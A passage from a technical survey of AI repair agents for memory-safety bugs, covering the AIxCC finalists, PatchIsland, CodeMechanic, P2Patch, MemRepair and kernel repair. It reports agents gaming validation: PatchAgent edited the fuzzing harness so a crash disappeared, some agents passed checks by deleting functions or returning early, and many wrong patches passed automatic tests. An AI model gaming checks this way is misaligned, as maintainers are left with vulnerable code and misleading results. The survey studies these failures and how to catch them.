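The direct comparison is clearer. On the 144 bugs that both agents patched, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated 37 pairs equal. Excluding ties, Kumushi won 63.6% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.4% to 72.7%. If each of these 107 decisions were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0065.

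This comparison measures more than whether a patch fixes the root cause, although Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that Kumushi fixes more root causes. Codex made only 34 symptom fixes, so in at least half of Kumushi's 68 wins, Codex had also fixed the root cause. The raters must have decided those cases on precision or unrelated edits. The exact number could differ slightly because the labels and the preferences came from separate votes. Comparing only the root-cause labels on the same 144 bugs would test the claim directly, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

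Kumushi's patches contained unrelated edits somewhat more often, although this difference could also be due to chance. Such edits give maintainers more to review and can introduce new bugs. For both agents, they were slightly more common in root-cause fixes than in symptom fixes, so they were not a sign of a shallow patch.

The raters agreed moderately well. In the table, raw agreement is how often two raters gave the same answer. Fleiss's kappa corrects this for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

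| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause or symptom, Kumushi | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Root cause or symptom, Codex | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated edits, Kumushi | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated edits, Codex | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Better patch | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Kappa is lower than one would expect from the raw agreement, partly because most patches were root-cause fixes, so two raters who guessed would often agree. But raters also agreed least often on which patch was better, and the significant result depends on that choice. Any two raters disagreed on about a third of the pairs of patches.

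The raters were also students recruited by the researchers whose system they were judging. Blinding guards against open favouritism, but the raters' standard could still favour Kumushi, whose prompt ranks fixes in much the same way as they did. Codex had no such advice. The projects' maintainers might also have judged the fixes differently, since they know which inputs a format is meant to allow and how much change they are willing to review.

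Wang and colleagues, using a figure from a 2014 study, estimate that an expert needs 16 minutes to label a patch. At that rate, three labels for each of 305 patches take over 240 hours. They did not have PatchAgent's 128 plausible patches labelled, so the study doesn't show whether Kumushi fixes more root causes than PatchAgent does.

### How symptom fixes fail

Wang and colleagues also sorted the patches by repair strategy. Five kinds of symptom fix account for 48 of the 57. The examples in the table apply each kind to the image parser:

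| Kind | What the patch does | In the image parser | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a check right at the failing operation | Stop the loop in `fill_row` at the end of the buffer | 7 | 13 |
| Downstream guard | Protects one function that uses the bad data, but not others | Limit the rows in `fill_canvas`, so that `invert` still overflows | 5 | 4 |
| Value masking | Clamps, pads or replaces the bad value | Allocate 65,536 extra bytes, enough for this file but not for larger images | 4 | 4 |
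| Corrupt-state tolerance | Detects the bad state after it has arisen and works around it | Skip the fill if the buffer is smaller than width × height | 4 | 4 |
| Trigger block | Rejects only the kind of input seen in the PoC | Reject images of exactly 300 × 219 pixels | 0 | 3 |

Of the other nine, three fixed one crash location but left another path to the same defect open. Three prevented a use-after-free by keeping the object in memory, but did not correct the code that had released it too early. Two changed code unrelated to the crash, and one added a check that did not work.

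Codex made 16 crash-site guards or trigger blocks and Kumushi made 7, which accounts for most of the difference between the agents. These are the narrowest kinds of patch, so Kumushi's ranking or advice seems to have had the intended effect, although the numbers are small.

The root-cause fixes were much more alike. The most common strategy was to add a bounds check, which Kumushi did 43 times and Codex 42, together about a third of all root-cause fixes. An added `if` therefore doesn't by itself mean that a patch is shallow. The largest difference was in checks that reject invalid input where it enters the program, as in libsndfile. Kumushi made 12 of these and Codex 4, which accounts for most of Kumushi's lead in root-cause fixes. Only 4 of the 248 root-cause fixes changed a type, the correct repair for line 23 of the image parser.

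Wang and colleagues suggest that a program could recognise many symptom fixes by their location. It would compare the edited functions with Kumushi's ranking and flag patches that change only functions on the crash stack. This would catch the guard in `fill_row`, but it would also flag the correct fix for the image parser, because `parse_image` is on the crash stack too. False alarms could be common, because in a study of Firefox crashes that Wang and colleagues cite, about 60% of the fixes changed a function on the stack. In libxml2, both agents edited the same line, so location can't distinguish their patches.

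## The AI Cyber Challenge systems and PatchIsland: repair inside a running fuzzing pipeline

The experiments so far gave each agent one crash at a time, with a working PoC input and a project that built. In a fuzzing service, crashes arrive around the clock, and many come from the same mistake. Nobody has checked that each one can be reproduced, and the project may not build. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge ran repair agents under these conditions for almost six days without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition with its health counterpart, ARPA-H.

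### What goes wrong in a live pipeline

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and logs of all seven finalists and finds that the teams lost many points because of ordinary engineering problems.

Duplicate crashes were a problem in the AI Cyber Challenge. One finalist, Lacrosse, submitted over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability. Grouping crashes too broadly is also a mistake. The proxy program shadowsocks-libev had five heap overflows in one function that differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as the same bug.

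Some crashes were flaky. A bug in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, appeared only when the input ran a second time. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems ran them only once and discarded valid ones. Flakiness also affects patch validation, because a system that replays such an input once and sees no crash could accept a patch that does nothing.

Builds caused the most problems. Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, has 47 harnesses of about 455 MB each, and one of its tasks needed around a terabyte of disk space. This probably explains why two of the top three systems scored little after the first half of the event. Atlantis, the winner, allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability. The build took most of that time on one Wireshark bug that Atlantis's own agent could repair in the lab.

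### The task and the scoring

The run began in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model calls. The scored tasks used 24 OSS-Fuzz projects in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 of them in C. They wrote most of these by hand so that models couldn't recall a published fix. Tasks that covered a whole project lasted 12 hours, and tasks that covered one recent change lasted six.

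A correct patch earned three to six points and a PoC input one or two, depending on how early it came in. An accuracy factor then reduced a team's score on each task. If half of the submissions were correct, the team lost 6%, and at 40% correct it lost 13%. Both figures fit the formula

`1 − (1 − r)^4`

where `r` is the share of correct submissions. A few wrong patches therefore cost almost nothing, but the penalty grew quickly once most of them were wrong.

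The organisers tested each patch against every team's PoC inputs, so a patch could fail on a variant that only another team had found. They also ran functional tests, some hidden, and experts read the patches after the event.

Together, the teams found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. That is 86% and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities found, but 43 of 54 would be 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the announcement, uses an earlier total of 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11, all in Java, so none of the six real C bugs got a patch. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

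The often-quoted cost of $152 is an average per successful task, and a task could be a PoC input, a patch, a verdict on a static-analysis alert or a bundle linking these. The teams spent a total of $359,000, which corresponds to about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Zhang, Park and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, so DARPA presumably counted duplicates as well. The teams spent about $3,600 for each of their 99 correct patches, but that includes the cost of finding the bugs.

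### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

All three systems give their agents the sanitizer report and tools for searching the code, and all three rebuild the program, replay PoC inputs and run the project's tests. They differ in most other respects:

| | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | RoboDuck (Theori) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Eight independent ones | Four in a fixed sequence | A patch writer that can question a second agent about the code |
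| Extra information | Debugger, bytes of the PoC input | Reports from up to 15 PoC inputs | Static analysis, code coverage, bytes of the PoC input |
| Replay | One input while patching, all known ones before submission | Up to 15 inputs per sanitizer | All known inputs |
| Choice of patch | First valid one | Smallest set that covers all known inputs | No such selection |

**Atlantis** runs six agents built by Team Atlanta and two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how they differ. MultiRetrieval fetches code, writes a patch and tests it in a single loop, up to ten times. MultiRetrieval sometimes ran out of context, so Prism divides the same work among groups of agents for analysis, patching and evaluation. Martian searches for the cause with tools modelled on CodeRover-S, and a separate agent then edits one function at a time. ClaudeLike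 sends helper agents to search the code, so the main agent sees only their answers. This could also reduce the drift that Wang and colleagues saw in PatchAgent. Eraser uses a model the team trained to request the right pieces of code.

Before writing a patch, the sixth agent, Vincent, lists rules that the program should obey. Team Atlanta built it after the other agents failed to fix a double free in the web server nginx. The bug is in the function that handles the `Prefer` request header. nginx allocates memory for the first such header in a request, frees it at the second but leaves the old pointer in place, and frees it again at the third. The other agents kept setting the pointer to null after the first `free`. The intended fix also ends the request with an error, because a request with several of these headers is invalid. One of Vincent's rules for this bug concerns how nginx must respond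 to invalid headers, which ASan's report doesn't cover.

Atlantis submits the first valid patch that any agent produces. Early patches earned more points, and waiting for every agent could have stalled the system if one hung.

**Buttercup** uses separate agents to find the root cause, choose a fix strategy, write the patch and review what went wrong. Trail of Bits chose cheaper models because it expected them to be good enough if the problem was divided well. Each time a new PoC input arrives, Buttercup recalculates the smallest set of patches that prevents the crashes from all known inputs, then submits any patches in that set that it hasn't already sent.

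**RoboDuck** also writes patches for suspected bugs when it has no PoC input, so it can't test those patches by replaying one. To limit the risk, it waits at least 45 minutes before submitting them and checks how well its other patches have done.

| | Vulnerabilities found | Patches counted | Correct | Spending | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 37 | 31 (83.8%) | $103,300 | 392.8 |
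| Buttercup | 28 | 24 | 19 (79.2%) | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 34 | 63 | 20 (31.7%) | $31,800 | 210.7 |

RoboDuck made one more correct patch than Buttercup, but it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and would otherwise have finished second. Most of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and Zhang, Park and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The totals are a poor measure of how well each design repairs bugs, because Atlantis kept working throughout while the other two largely dropped out.

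### PatchIsland step by step

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes the patching part of Atlantis as a system that can be attached to any continuous fuzzing service. A coordinator receives the crashes, and four workers run the agents on separate machines or in separate containers, so a crashed worker can restart without affecting the others.

1. When a crash arrives, the coordinator replays its input on the patches that already exist. If one of them stops the crash, the coordinator treats it as a duplicate and discards it.
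2. Otherwise, it sends the crash to the workers. Each worker runs its agents one after another until one of them produces a patch that builds, stops the crash and passes the tests.
3. The coordinator takes the first such patch to come back.
4. It replays the waiting crashes on the new patch and removes those that no longer occur.
5. It also replays the inputs that belong to earlier patches. If the new patch stops all the inputs of an older one, it replaces that patch, so the developers don't get two patches for one bug.

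Comparing patches this way has an advantage over comparing crash stacks, because one mistake can crash a program in many places. It can also correct a patch that fixes only a symptom. Suppose the first patch for the image parser is the guard on line 5, and an input with the inversion flag arrives later. The guarded program still crashes in `invert`, so the coordinator asks for another patch. Because the agents start again from the original source, their patch has to prevent both overflows. It therefore also stops the first input and replaces the guard.

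In Atlantis, however, the second input might never reach that stage. An earlier component passes on only crashes whose stack traces look new, and both inputs crash the unpatched parser on line 6 with the same stack.

The method also depends on patch quality. If an agent made `parse_image` reject every file, no input would crash the parser, and the coordinator would discard every later bug in it as a duplicate. Kim, Min and colleagues mention a related risk they call a "superman patch", a complicated patch that deals with several bugs at once and replaces simpler ones.

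### Which agent goes first

Taking the first valid patch favours fast agents, and some of these passed the checks with patches that removed a function or returned early. Each worker therefore starts with the agents that most often wrote correct patches during development. Agents that run at the same time use models from different providers, so one provider's rate limit can't stop them all. In the tests, the first-choice agent produced 91% of the successful repairs.

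One reason to combine agents is that they fail on different bugs. Team Atlanta tested this idea on 22 C vulnerabilities that it had prepared after finishing the agents. MultiRetrieval patched 20. Martian and ClaudeLike failed on most of the bugs they tried, but both patched one of the two that MultiRetrieval missed. Aider, the simplest agent, patched the other.

The other reason is reliability. During the final, the language server that Martian relies on failed to start, and MultiRetrieval hit a rate limit, but other agents continued. PatchIsland also keeps some build environments with a compiler cache and some without, because the cache saves time but doesn't work for every project.

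The coordinator has no such backup. The systemd source contains a symbolic link that can point to a missing file, and the coordinator failed when it tried to check that file's timestamp. As a result, PatchIsland never started on this task and didn't patch three vulnerabilities that Atlantis had already found.

### Results on 92 vulnerabilities

After the competition, Kim, Min and colleagues ran PatchIsland on 92 planted vulnerabilities. It produced plausible patches for 84 (91.3%), including 50 of the 53 in C. A patch counts as plausible if the patched program builds, no longer crashes on the proof-of-concept input and passes the functional tests.

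The set is larger than the 63 vulnerabilities of the scored final, and the extra ones probably come from the practice rounds. For curl, FreeRDP, libexif, Commons Compress and Tika, the number of extra vulnerabilities equals the number in the last practice round, 24 in total. Team Atlanta kept improving its agents after that round, so the 91% may be somewhat inflated.

Kim, Min and colleagues also ran each of their own agents five times on every bug and counted it as a success if any run worked:

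| Agent | Patched, of 92 |
|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 84 |
| Prism | 84 |
| Vincent | 83 |
| Martian | 76 |
| ClaudeLike | 72 |
| At least one of the five | 87 |

Running the best agent five times repaired as many bugs as running all of PatchIsland, and all the agents together repaired only three more. Using different agents therefore adds little on prepared bugs like these. It helps more in a live event, because the other agents can continue if one stops working entirely.

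The comparison with the rival systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, is harder to interpret. Kim, Min and colleagues report 57 patches for one and 16 for the other, but they attribute the 57 to Buttercup in their results table and to RoboDuck in their conclusion. They also separated the patching components from the full systems, which could have broken them. System errors ended 20 of the 92 attempts for one rival and 8 for the other, while PatchIsland had none.

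### Results in the live event

PatchIsland submitted passing patches for 42 bugs in the final, and the organisers accepted 31. Kim, Min and colleagues later read the patches and sorted them by whether the organisers had planted the bug:

| | Passing patches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Other bugs | 14 | 4 | 10 |

They attribute the gap to the tests. The organisers had written functional tests for the planted vulnerabilities but not for the other bugs, so almost any patch that stopped one of those other crashes could pass. The two groups may differ in other ways too, but the same agents got one patch in 28 wrong on the planted vulnerabilities and ten in 14 wrong on the other bugs, which suggests that the tests matter a great deal.

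One of the better patches was for the JSON parser in shadowsocks-libev. Before reading the keyword `true`, the parser checked for at least three remaining characters when it needed four. The checks for `false` and `null` had the same mistake, though Atlantis had found no crashing input for them. The agent's patch corrected all three checks.

Removing duplicates also worked fairly well. PatchIsland recognised 65 of 122 PoC inputs as duplicates. Another 17 inputs came from two vulnerabilities that it couldn't patch, so it had nothing to compare them with.

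### Where "16% to 38%" comes from

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark that includes the top three systems. The paper states that 16% to 38% of the patches by Team Atlanta and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, were semantically wrong despite passing all automatic validation. That range comes from the study by Zhang, Park and colleagues, but it combines two different measurements.

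The 16% is from the live final, where 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches were wrong. The 38% is from a lab experiment. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran Claude Code and MultiRetrieval three times on each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and reviewed the passing patches by hand. At least two security experts checked the labels.

| Patches | Setting | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, counted submissions | Live final | 6 of 37 (16%) |
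| Team Atlanta, passing patches | Live final, team's own review | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Claude Code, passing patches | Lab | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval, passing patches | Lab | 26 of 57 (46%) |

The six wrong patches behind the 16% may not have passed every automatic check. Kim, Han and colleagues report that Team Atlanta submitted 48 patches and that six of them failed functional tests. If these are the same six, the 16% doesn't measure wrong patches that passed validation, and the 26% is the better figure for the live event. MultiRetrieval's 46% is the right figure for a comparison with Claude Code under equal conditions. All four rates include Java bugs. Many of the researchers behind the lab study belonged to Team Atlanta, though they hardly favoured their own agent.

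Some of the wrong patches fixed only the symptom, for example by clearing a dangling pointer in the calling code and leaving the faulty memory function unchanged. Others stopped the crash but broke something else. In the image library libavif, a patch produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels. In shadowsocks-libev, an extra `break` made part of the encoding code unreachable. One Wireshark patch used the length declared in the packet instead of the length the program had verified.

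More replays would not catch errors like these, because the program no longer crashes, but they can catch incomplete fixes. The more accurate finalists tended to use several PoC inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the result. Shellphish, which finished fifth, fuzzed each patch for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. Zhang, Park and colleagues think this was due partly to the strict filtering and partly to the particular bugs Shellphish patched.

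## CodeMechanic, P2Patch and MemRepair: debuggers, extra exploits and stored repairs

Many of the wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge passed because the agents could edit almost anything and the checks tested only part of the program. Three systems from 2026 change different parts of the repair loop. CodeMechanic restricts the agent to one kind of edit, P2Patch tests each patch against new exploits before accepting it, and MemRepair gives the agent records of earlier repairs and failures.

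### CodeMechanic: a guard from the bounds condition

PatchAgent once "repaired" a heap overflow in the video library libavc by changing how the fuzzing harness allocates its buffers. The crash disappeared, but the library was as vulnerable as before. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, use this case to argue that an agent whose patches nobody reviews shouldn't be free to edit whatever it likes. CodeMechanic may only insert a check directly before the invalid access. The check ends the program if

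`ptr < buf_begin || ptr + sizeof(*ptr) > buf_end`

where `ptr` is the address the program is about to use, `sizeof(*ptr)` is the number of bytes it will access there, and `buf_begin` and `buf_end` are the start of the object and the first address after it. The sign `||` means "or". In the image parser, the guard would go in front of line 6:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < img->width; i++) {
    uint8_t *p = &img->pixels[start + i];
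    if (p < img->pixels || p + 1 > img->pixels + img->size)
        exit(0);
    img->pixels[start + i] = colour;
}
```

At the 165th write, `p` is `0x6110000000e4`, the end of the block. `p + 1` is one byte past it, so the program exits before writing out of bounds.

To find the right expressions, CodeMechanic works with a paused program:

1. It rebuilds the program with full debugging information and replays the PoC input under the debugger GDB, which stops at the crash site.
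2. The model proposes an expression for the pointer. CodeMechanic compares its value with the bad address in ASan's report.
3. The model proposes expressions for the start and end of the object, and CodeMechanic compares them with the block in the report.
4. One agent turns the expressions into the condition. Another inserts the guard and corrects any compiler errors.

The comparison in step 3 would catch an easy mistake in the image parser. A model might calculate the end of the canvas as `img->pixels` plus width times height (65,700 bytes). The block in the report has only 164 bytes, so CodeMechanic would reject that expression.

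The names can be hard to find in the source. In one libxml2 crash, the failing line contains only the macro `CUR`, and even 100 lines of surrounding code don't mention the buffer. GDB doesn't recognize the macro. In that case, CodeMechanic prompts the model to look it up, which gives `*ctxt->input->cur`. A search tool then removes the last part of the expression and looks for other uses of `ctxt->input`, which leads to the fields `base` and `end`.

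### Why the guard is only temporary

The guard is in the same place as the one-line symptom fix for the image parser, but it ends the program in `fill_row`, so `invert` never runs. The guard therefore also stops the variant input.

But line 23 is still wrong, and a valid image of 300 × 219 pixels now shuts down the whole program. In a server, one such file would end every other user's session too. Zheng and colleagues accept this trade. An attacker who could have taken over the program can now only stop it, and the developers have time to write a real repair. They call the result a temporary mitigation for this reason. (Their examples exit with status 0, which conventionally means success, so a script that runs the program might not notice that anything went wrong.)

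They tested CodeMechanic on 101 buffer overflows from ARVO: 81 on the heap, 12 in global variables and 8 on the stack. CodeMechanic, PatchAgent and SAN2PATCH all used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had up to five attempts per bug. A patch was plausible if ASan's error no longer appeared on the PoC input. The researchers then read every plausible patch:

| System | Plausible | Acceptable | Equivalent to the developers' fix | Cost for all 101 bugs |
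|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 | $9.90 |
| SAN2PATCH | 45 | 17 | 4 | $106.39 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 | $7.92 |

"Acceptable" patches stop the reported access without breaking intended behaviour, although some silently mishandle malformed input. Of the plausible patches, 67% of CodeMechanic's and 64% of PatchAgent's were acceptable, so the restriction increased the number of acceptable patches but hardly changed their share. The limit of three validations per attempt may also have lowered PatchAgent's results, since it had used far more in its own study.

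The column for equivalent patches is puzzling because developers rarely fix a parser by making it exit. The reviewers presumably compared which inputs each patch stops and ignored what the program does afterwards.

With a single attempt at each of the 101 bugs, CodeMechanic averaged 37 plausible patches. Most of its failures came before it wrote any code. It couldn't identify the pointer for 23 bugs, and it couldn't find the bounds for 33 of the remaining 78. When it had all three expressions, it produced a plausible patch 82% of the time.

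Most of the 17 unacceptable patches had one of two faults. Some guards were too strict. One protected an access to `s[i]` with a range that ended just before `s[i]`, so the program always exited there, even on valid input. Neither check caught this, because the comparison with ASan's report rejects only ranges that extend beyond the block, and the replay can't crash a program that exits early. Other guards contained a memory address copied from the debugger. Addresses change from run to run, so such a guard may leave the bug exploitable. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a person review any guard that contains a fixed number.

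CodeMechanic patched only two of the eight stack overflows, fewer than either tool it was compared with, because ASan doesn't report exact bounds for stack objects. It doesn't attempt use-after-free or double-free bugs. The pointer in a use-after-free is usually within the block's old bounds, and a normal build doesn't record whether the block is still allocated.

### Using a debugger to find the cause

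CodeMechanic uses the debugger to describe the crash site precisely. Other agents also use one to examine the program's state elsewhere in the run. *Agent That Debugs* sets breakpoints, has the model infer what the program's state should be at each, and compares this with the actual values. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds reverse execution. Its agent records a crashing run with a tool called rr and can then step backwards through it. The agent can also set a watchpoint, which stops the program whenever a chosen piece of memory changes.

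On the image parser, an agent could watch `img->size` and run the program backwards from the crash. It would stop at line 26, where `img->size` is set to 164 from `size`, and the debugger would also show a width of 300 and a height of 219. The agent wouldn't need to decode the PoC input or guess which function to read.

The paper's example is the heap overflow in mruby that PatchAgent failed to repair with any of its five models. A Ruby program removes a method, but mruby leaves the method in a cache and later calls it from there. The function that should have cleared the cache finished long before the crash. DebugHarness inspects the method just before the bad call, identifies it as an outdated cache entry, and traces it to the missing cleanup. A guard at the crash site, such as CodeMechanic would write, would not clear the outdated entry from the cache.

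Sun and colleagues report that DebugHarness patched about 90% of the bugs in SEC-bench, a set of 200 real C and C++ vulnerabilities from 29 projects, compared with 57.5% for PatchAgent. A bug counted as patched if the patch passed automatic checks, and the agent could write any kind of patch, so the figure doesn't show how often the better view of the program led it to fix the root cause.

### P2Patch: attacking the patched program

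P2Patch uses one agent to attack and another to patch. The patching agent can edit the source freely, but the test gets harder as the repair goes on. Each exploit is an input or a small test program, together with the command that runs it. A separate control program runs every exploit and records it as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive, so a patch that breaks the test setup isn't counted as blocking the exploit.

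A run has these steps:

1. The attacking agent receives a description of the weakness and the code locations involved. It has three attempts to write an exploit that works on the original program.
2. The patching agent edits the source until the program blocks that exploit.
3. The attacking agent receives the patched program and looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent has to block both the new exploit and the first one. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to four times.
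5. The control program replays all the exploits found during the run and checks that the patch hasn't broken behaviour that worked before. Two people then review the patch.

The attacking agent can't keep changes to the program's source, since it could otherwise make the program easier to exploit. The patching agent can't keep changes to the exploits, since it could otherwise delete the ones used to test its patch.

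Step 3 attacks the patched program, so it can find crashes that Kumushi would miss because it generates its variants on the unpatched program. If the patching agent only adds the guard on line 5 of the image parser, the attacking agent can still crash `invert` by setting the inversion flag.

In 41 of the 101 runs, one for each vulnerability, the attacking agent defeated a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. This happened less often for C and C++ (12 of 41 runs) than for Java (29 of 60). *P2Patch* treats the 41% as an upper limit because some of these successes may be close copies of an earlier exploit. The control program rejects exact repeats but doesn't check whether a new exploit differs in any important way.

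### Keeping the grading exploits hidden

Exploits used to develop a patch can't also measure how complete it is, so the researchers wrote another set by hand before scoring and hid it from the agents. The control program loads this set only after the repair has ended. Some of these exploits work on the vulnerable version but fail on the officially fixed one. Others still work after the official fix, which means the fix is incomplete.

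For each bug and each kind of hidden exploit, the score is

`coverage = blocked / (blocked + reproduced)`

A patch's coverage is the share of exploits it blocks, excluding inconclusive runs. If a patch blocks three exploits, a fourth still works and a fifth times out, its coverage is 3/4. The study averages these scores over all the bugs, giving a system zero for any bug where it produced no accepted patch.

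The baseline was a single pass by the same coding agent, Claude Code, with the same description but no exploits. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Hidden exploits | Language | Bugs | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the official fix | C and C++ | 41 | 0.857 | 0.913 |
| Blocked by the official fix | Java | 60 | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Left open by the official fix | C and C++ | 12 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
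| Left open by the official fix | Java | 28 | 0.494 | 0.643 |

The C and C++ bugs are mostly memory errors, with a few others such as divisions by zero. The Java bugs are of other kinds, such as extracting an archive's files outside the target folder, so there is less evidence for memory-safety repair than the headline result suggests. On exploits that the official fix blocks, P2Patch did better on seven of the 41 C and C++ bugs, worse on one and equally well on 33. The improvement in the third row comes from four bugs.

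A comparison over both languages measured the effect of the first exploit separately from that of the later attacks. Having a working exploit before the first edit raised coverage by 0.027 on the paths that the official fix closes, which could be due to chance. The repeated attacks raised coverage by a further 0.038 on those paths and by 0.154 on the paths that the official fix leaves open, and both gains were statistically significant. Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds.

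The study also graded older systems with the hidden exploits, again using Claude Haiku 4.5. LoopRepair scored 0.33 on 39 shared bugs, compared with 0.93 for P2Patch. PatchAgent came much closer, scoring 0.84 on 16 bugs to P2Patch's 0.93. P2Patch cost $2.09 per bug on average, compared with $0.45 for the single pass.

More exploits make it harder for an incomplete patch to pass, but they don't favour a fix at the root cause. In the image parser, one guard in `fill_row` and another in `invert` would block both exploits and could earn full coverage with line 23 unchanged. Exploits also don't detect lost features. When P2Patch ran with a cheaper model, GPT-5.6-luna, human reviewers rejected 26 finished patches that had passed all the automatic checks. P2Patch also has to create its own first exploit, and it failed to do this for two of the C bugs, although a fuzzing service would already have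 a PoC input for those.

### MemRepair: three layers of memory

The systems so far start each bug with no record of the previous one. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *MemRepair*, give the agent three kinds of stored experience:

- **Past fixes.** This layer holds 14,063 developer fixes for known vulnerabilities, collected up to 2024, with a description and the code change.
- **Security patterns.** When MemRepair repairs a bug, it saves a short explanation of why the patch worked.
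- **Corrected failures.** If a patch fails and a later one passes, MemRepair saves the failed patch, the change that made it work and a rule drawn from the two.

MemRepair first looks for entries with the same project, programming language and weakness class in MITRE's catalogue. If it finds fewer than two, it adds entries from other projects. A separate model turns each description into a list of numbers, and MemRepair ranks the entries by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It searches the corrected failures only after a patch fails, looking for similar failed patches. A run ends after three failures.

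The search excludes the bug's own CVE and any later-numbered CVEs from the same project, to keep the answer out of the prompt. An entry with an earlier number could still contain the fix, because developers sometimes close several CVEs with one change.

A bug in gpac shows how a stored lesson can help with a repair. The program adds 10 to a size from the input file, and the sum wraps around, so the program allocates a tiny buffer and copies the full data into it. Line 23 of the image parser has almost the same mistake. OpenHands, a general coding agent, corrected the calculation but left the later copy unprotected. MemRepair retrieved a note that checking the allocation alone is not enough, and it added a size check before the write.

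Liu and colleagues tested MemRepair on SEC-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2. A patch had to stop the crash and pass the existing tests. They also ran it with only one layer at a time, and with none:

| Version | Repaired, of 200 | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 58.0% | $0.26 |
| Corrected failures only | 50.5% | $0.19 |
| Security patterns only | 48.0% | $0.20 |
| Past fixes only | 42.0% | $0.20 |
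| No memory | 36.0% | $0.21 |
| OpenHands, same model and checks | 38.5% | $0.18 |

Memory as a whole raised the rate by 22 percentage points. Corrected failures and security patterns differ by only five bugs, so their ranking is uncertain. The study also did not test the complete system with one layer removed, a test that would show how much the layers overlap.

Two further tests of MemRepair provide little evidence about how well it repairs memory-safety bugs. It repaired 58.2% of 225 Python, JavaScript and Go vulnerabilities from the PatchEval benchmark, and 30.6% of a set of general C++ issues.

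### What a stored repair is worth

A stronger model can matter more than stored repairs. *Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoRepair, a similar system that retries unsolved bugs for up to 15 rounds. With GPT-5-mini, its agent repaired 77.5% of SEC-bench bugs without stored experience, compared with MemRepair's 58%, though EvoRepair's agent also had more attempts. Adding experience raised its rate to 87%. The gain from experience ranged from four extra bugs repaired with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 76 with Qwen3.5-Plus.

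Hu and colleagues also found that showing an agent raw patches from past fixes can reduce the number of bugs it repairs. In the first round on PatchEval, GPT-5-mini repaired 78 bugs without examples, 57 with similar developer patches in the prompt, and 105 with written lessons from earlier repair attempts. PatchEval contains no C or C++, but the result is consistent with MemRepair's table, where past fixes helped least. The lessons raised the cost of running the whole benchmark with GPT-5-mini only slightly, from $174 to $194.

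Stored repairs can't make up for weak validation. In ImageMagick, MemRepair fixed a memory leak in one file but missed the same leak in a second file that the test never ran. In njs, a JavaScript engine, the code that handles promises creates an invalid object that later crashes the interpreter. The developers corrected the promise code, while MemRepair added a check in the interpreter. Liu and colleagues call the two fixes behaviourally equivalent, but the check protects only one place that uses the object, so it seems to fix the symptom rather than the cause.

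Both patches passed, so MemRepair would store both as successful repairs and could offer them as examples for the next bug. *ContraFix*, by many of the same researchers, warns that reused experience can repeat a wrong condition or location. ContraFix also stores past repairs. It passed SEC-bench's checks on 92% of the bugs, but a review found only 58.2% of its passing patches semantically correct. At that rate, about four in ten examples would be wrong in a memory that saves every passing patch.

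## Linux kernel crashes and patches sent to maintainers

Almost every step of the repair loop is slower or less reliable for the Linux kernel, because the kernel controls the hardware and every other program on the machine, and a crash can stop everything. The programs in the earlier experiments mostly build within minutes, run for seconds and can crash without harming anything else. A kernel patch also needs approval from the maintainers, who by November 2026 had received hundreds of reports and proposed patches from OpenAI alone.

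### Why the loop is harder in the kernel

Syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer, had exposed over 5,000 bugs by 2025. Its inputs are small programs that make unusual sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. A service called Syzbot runs Syzkaller on the newest kernel code and emails each new crash to the developers' mailing list. According to *CRASHFIXER* (Mathai, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), the email contains the type of error, the function where it occurred, the kernel version, the build settings, and a PoC program, the kernel equivalent of a PoC input.

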